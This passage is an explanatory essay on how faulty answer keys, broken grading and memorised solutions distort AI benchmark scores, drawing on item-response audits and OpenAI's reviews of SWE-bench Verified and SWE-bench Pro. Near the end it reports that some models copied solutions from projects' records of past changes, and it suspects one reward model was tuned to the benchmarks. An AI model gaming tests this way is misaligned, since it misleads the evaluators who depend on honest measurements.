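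Faulty questions can distort a benchmark's scores even when all questions carry equal weight, especially once the best models solve nearly everything. If 5% of the questions are faulty, a model that solves 99% of the sound ones and none of the faulty ones will have about five in six of its failures on faulty questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that about 5% of GSM8K's questions are invalid. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before a revision of the benchmark and second from the top afterwards.

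### What the stronger models' answers reveal

Discrimination, which measures how sharply success rises with ability, can often distinguish hard items from faulty ones when the pass rate can't. Suppose 20 of 100 models are strong. Eight strong models and two weaker ones solve a sound hard item. On an item with a wrong answer key, no strong model gets the point, but ten weaker ones do, by guessing or by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. Both items have a pass rate of 10% and a 1 − p weight of 0.9. The correlation between being strong and getting the point is 0.5 for the first item and −0.17 for the second.

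Truong and colleagues prove that negative correlations between two items, or between an item and the total score, can't occur if the Rasch model holds, so they are a warning sign. The Rasch model assumes that answers are independent among AI models of equal ability, so two items can covary only because the chance of answering each correctly depends on ability. That chance rises with ability for both items, so their covariance can't be negative. An item's covariance with the total score is its own variance plus its covariances with the other items, so it must be positive.

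*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) shows the difference using items from MMLU. One item had a correlation of 0.84 with the rest of the benchmark, and its pass rate rose with the models' general performance. Two others had correlations near or below zero, and some models that did well elsewhere did worse on them. Weighting by difficulty could give items like these two a great deal of influence, while weighting by discrimination would give them little or none.

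Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues had used this idea in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (2021). They fitted item response models to 161 systems' answers to 11,873 reading-comprehension questions from SQuAD 2.0, and allowed discrimination to be negative. They also gave each question a "feasibility", an upper limit on any system's chance of answering it correctly.

Rodriguez and colleagues then inspected sixty questions, including the ten with the most negative discrimination, and found many more errors among those ten than among questions with high discrimination. But the three people who judged the questions often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.344, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also tried ranking new systems with a small set of questions. Picking the hardest questions worked worse than picking at random, while picking the most discriminating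 ones worked better.

### An audit of seven benchmarks

Land and Bikel's audit used 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks test whether a model can pick the better of two or more responses to a prompt. The other three are multiple-choice tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and versions of GSM8K and MATH.

They first dropped 1,822 items, mostly ones on which every generative model gave the same answer. They estimated the models' abilities from items that agreed with the general ranking, so that faulty items wouldn't distort the scale. Then they held those abilities fixed and fitted two curves to every remaining item. Both come from the four-parameter model, whose ceiling d can allow for careless mistakes. Setting d to 1 gives the usual rising curve, and setting it to 0 gives a falling one:

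d = 1: P = c + (1 − c)L

d = 0: P = c(1 − L)

L rises from 0 to 1 with ability, so under the second formula the probability of matching the answer key falls from c for the weakest models to 0 for the strongest. If this falling curve fits better, the method flags the item.

Suppose five of the ten weaker models match the key of a two-option item and none of the ten stronger ones do. A falling curve can give the weaker models a 50% chance and the stronger ones almost none, for a log-likelihood of 10 ln 0.5, or −6.9. A rising curve fits best when it is flat at 25%, for a log-likelihood of −11.2. The difference is about 0.22 per model. Land and Bikel hand-checked all items that scored above 0.05, except those in GPQA.

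The method flagged 874 items. About 81% of them had wrong answer keys or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. The table compares how well three ways of ranking the items detect wrong keys, excluding items with no single best answer.

| Items ranked by | Wrong keys among the top 200 |
|---|---|
| How much better the falling curve fits | 95.0% |
| How often the ten ablest models miss the key | 91.5% |
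| How often all the models miss the key | 73.5% |

Nearly three-quarters of the items in the last row had wrong keys, and difficulty weighting would give these items the largest weights, because ranking items by how often the models miss the key is the same as ranking them by 1 − p. The proportion would probably be lower on a benchmark of difficult problems with carefully checked answers, since most of the items here ask which response is better.

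No outside experts confirmed these figures. GPT-5.4 decided which keys were wrong after reading other models' arguments for and against them. Land and Bikel checked by hand and found that it sometimes sided with the key when neither answer was clearly better, but they don't report how many mistakes it made overall. The method is somewhat circular, because it flags items on which strong models reject the key and then uses a strong model to judge whether the key is wrong. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of items, but the other models may share its biases.

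Truong and colleagues provide better evidence from human reviewers. They flagged 50 questions in each of nine benchmarks by their correlations with other questions, and had people with relevant knowledge check them. On the benchmark where this method did best, the reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the medical questions. A native speaker reviewed a set of Thai examinations, in which one question lacked its correct option because text-recognition software had misread a seven as a three.

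A scoring program can mark a right answer wrong even when the answer key is correct. On one GSM8K question, the program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Truong and colleagues found that about 30 of the first 100 questions were invalid, and that more than 90% of those had grading problems like this one. Such a question mostly tests whether a model formats its answers the way the program requires.

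More recent evidence also suggests that when models dispute an answer key, the key is usually wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions. The wrong keys affect only about 1.2% of the questions, but the 1 − p formula would give most of those questions very large weights if nearly all models reject their keys.

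### Difficulty that comes from the fault

Land and Bikel separately examined 27 items on which every generative model's answer differed from the key. They report that 22 had wrong keys and five had no clear best answer, so none was a sound hard question. Most of these items had only two options, which makes the result less surprising. If such an item were merely hard, models would match the key about half the time by guessing. When more than a hundred models all choose the other option, something besides difficulty must explain their choice. On a mathematics problem with no options, unanimous failure is much more likely to mean that the problem is hard.

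Making items harder can also introduce faults. RM-Bench, one of the seven benchmarks, creates its hard items by pairing a very short preferred response with a detailed rejected one, to test whether models value substance over style. In one pair, the preferred response to a programming task only restates the task in a sentence, while the rejected one contains a working program. The method flagged 32% of the hard conversation items and 15% of the easy versions.

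One real model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, resembled Model B in the example. It is a reward model, which scores other models' responses. It agreed with 78% of the flagged keys on the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it to do well on them. Land and Bikel couldn't see the training data, so they treat the result as a reason to investigate rather than proof.

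### Where the check fails

The check assumes that stronger models are more likely to be right, which isn't true of every sound question. It flagged six of the 165 GPQA questions in the audit, though Land and Bikel assumed that all the GPQA keys were correct. On these six, weaker models seemed to guess while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong answer. A wrong key would produce the same pattern. Some of the six keys may be wrong, but only someone who knows the subject can tell.

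Sound items can also look faulty when a benchmark mixes abilities. If an evaluator added a few items from OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards helpful answers, to HarmBench, which rewards refusals, the new items would probably correlate negatively with the total score and so appear faulty.

When no model gets an item right, its discrimination can't be estimated. An estimate based on a few lucky successes is little better than none. Suppose no model can solve an item, but three out of 100 get it right by chance. If 30 of the 100 models are strong, all three lucky ones will be weaker models 34% of the time, and the item will look faulty. At least two will be strong 21% of the time, and it will look like a good hard item.

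Using more models helps to find faulty questions, as long as the models aren't too alike. Of the 100 items Land and Bikel ranked highest, 98% had wrong answer keys when they used the full set of models, 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how faulty items and memorised answers can affect the same benchmark. Its 500 tasks come from real problem reports in open-source Python projects. A model passes a task if its changes to the code satisfy a set of hidden tests. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024, after three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks had errors, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

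OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using it in February. OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked every fault they reported. They found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks:

| Problem | Share of the 138 tasks |
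|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the task doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

One task's tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that appeared nowhere in the instructions. Another task described one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two others.

OpenAI chose the tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. But difficulty weighting would tend to give these tasks the most credit. The faults affect about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

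Some models solved tasks that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31, worth 6.2 percentage points. In one case the tests required a parameter that the instructions didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks.

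Memorised answers distort measured difficulty. If most models were trained on the solution to a hard task, its pass rate rises and its weight falls, so a new model that works out the solution itself gets little credit. If only the newest models were trained on it, the discrimination check can also miss a faulty task. Suppose the five strongest of 50 models have memorised the name that a faulty test requires, and the rest fail. The task has a pass rate of 10% and only strong models solve it, so it looks like an excellent hard item. This could easily happen, because newer models tend to be stronger and to have more recent training data.

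OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later in 2026 it found similar problems there. In this second audit, an automated check flagged 27.4% of the tasks and human reviewers flagged 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. Some tests were too strict, and others were so incomplete that a partial fix could pass, which makes a task look easier than it is. According to The Decoder, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

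Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish the results of its audits and checks for leaked answers, along with a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. In the 100-item example, removing the five faulty items would put Model A ahead under either scoring rule. But organisers shouldn't automatically delete every item that the strongest models fail, because that would raise those models' scores and remove the hard questions on which they all make the same mistake. It is safer to have experts check the items with the lowest pass rates first, without telling them which answers the models chose.
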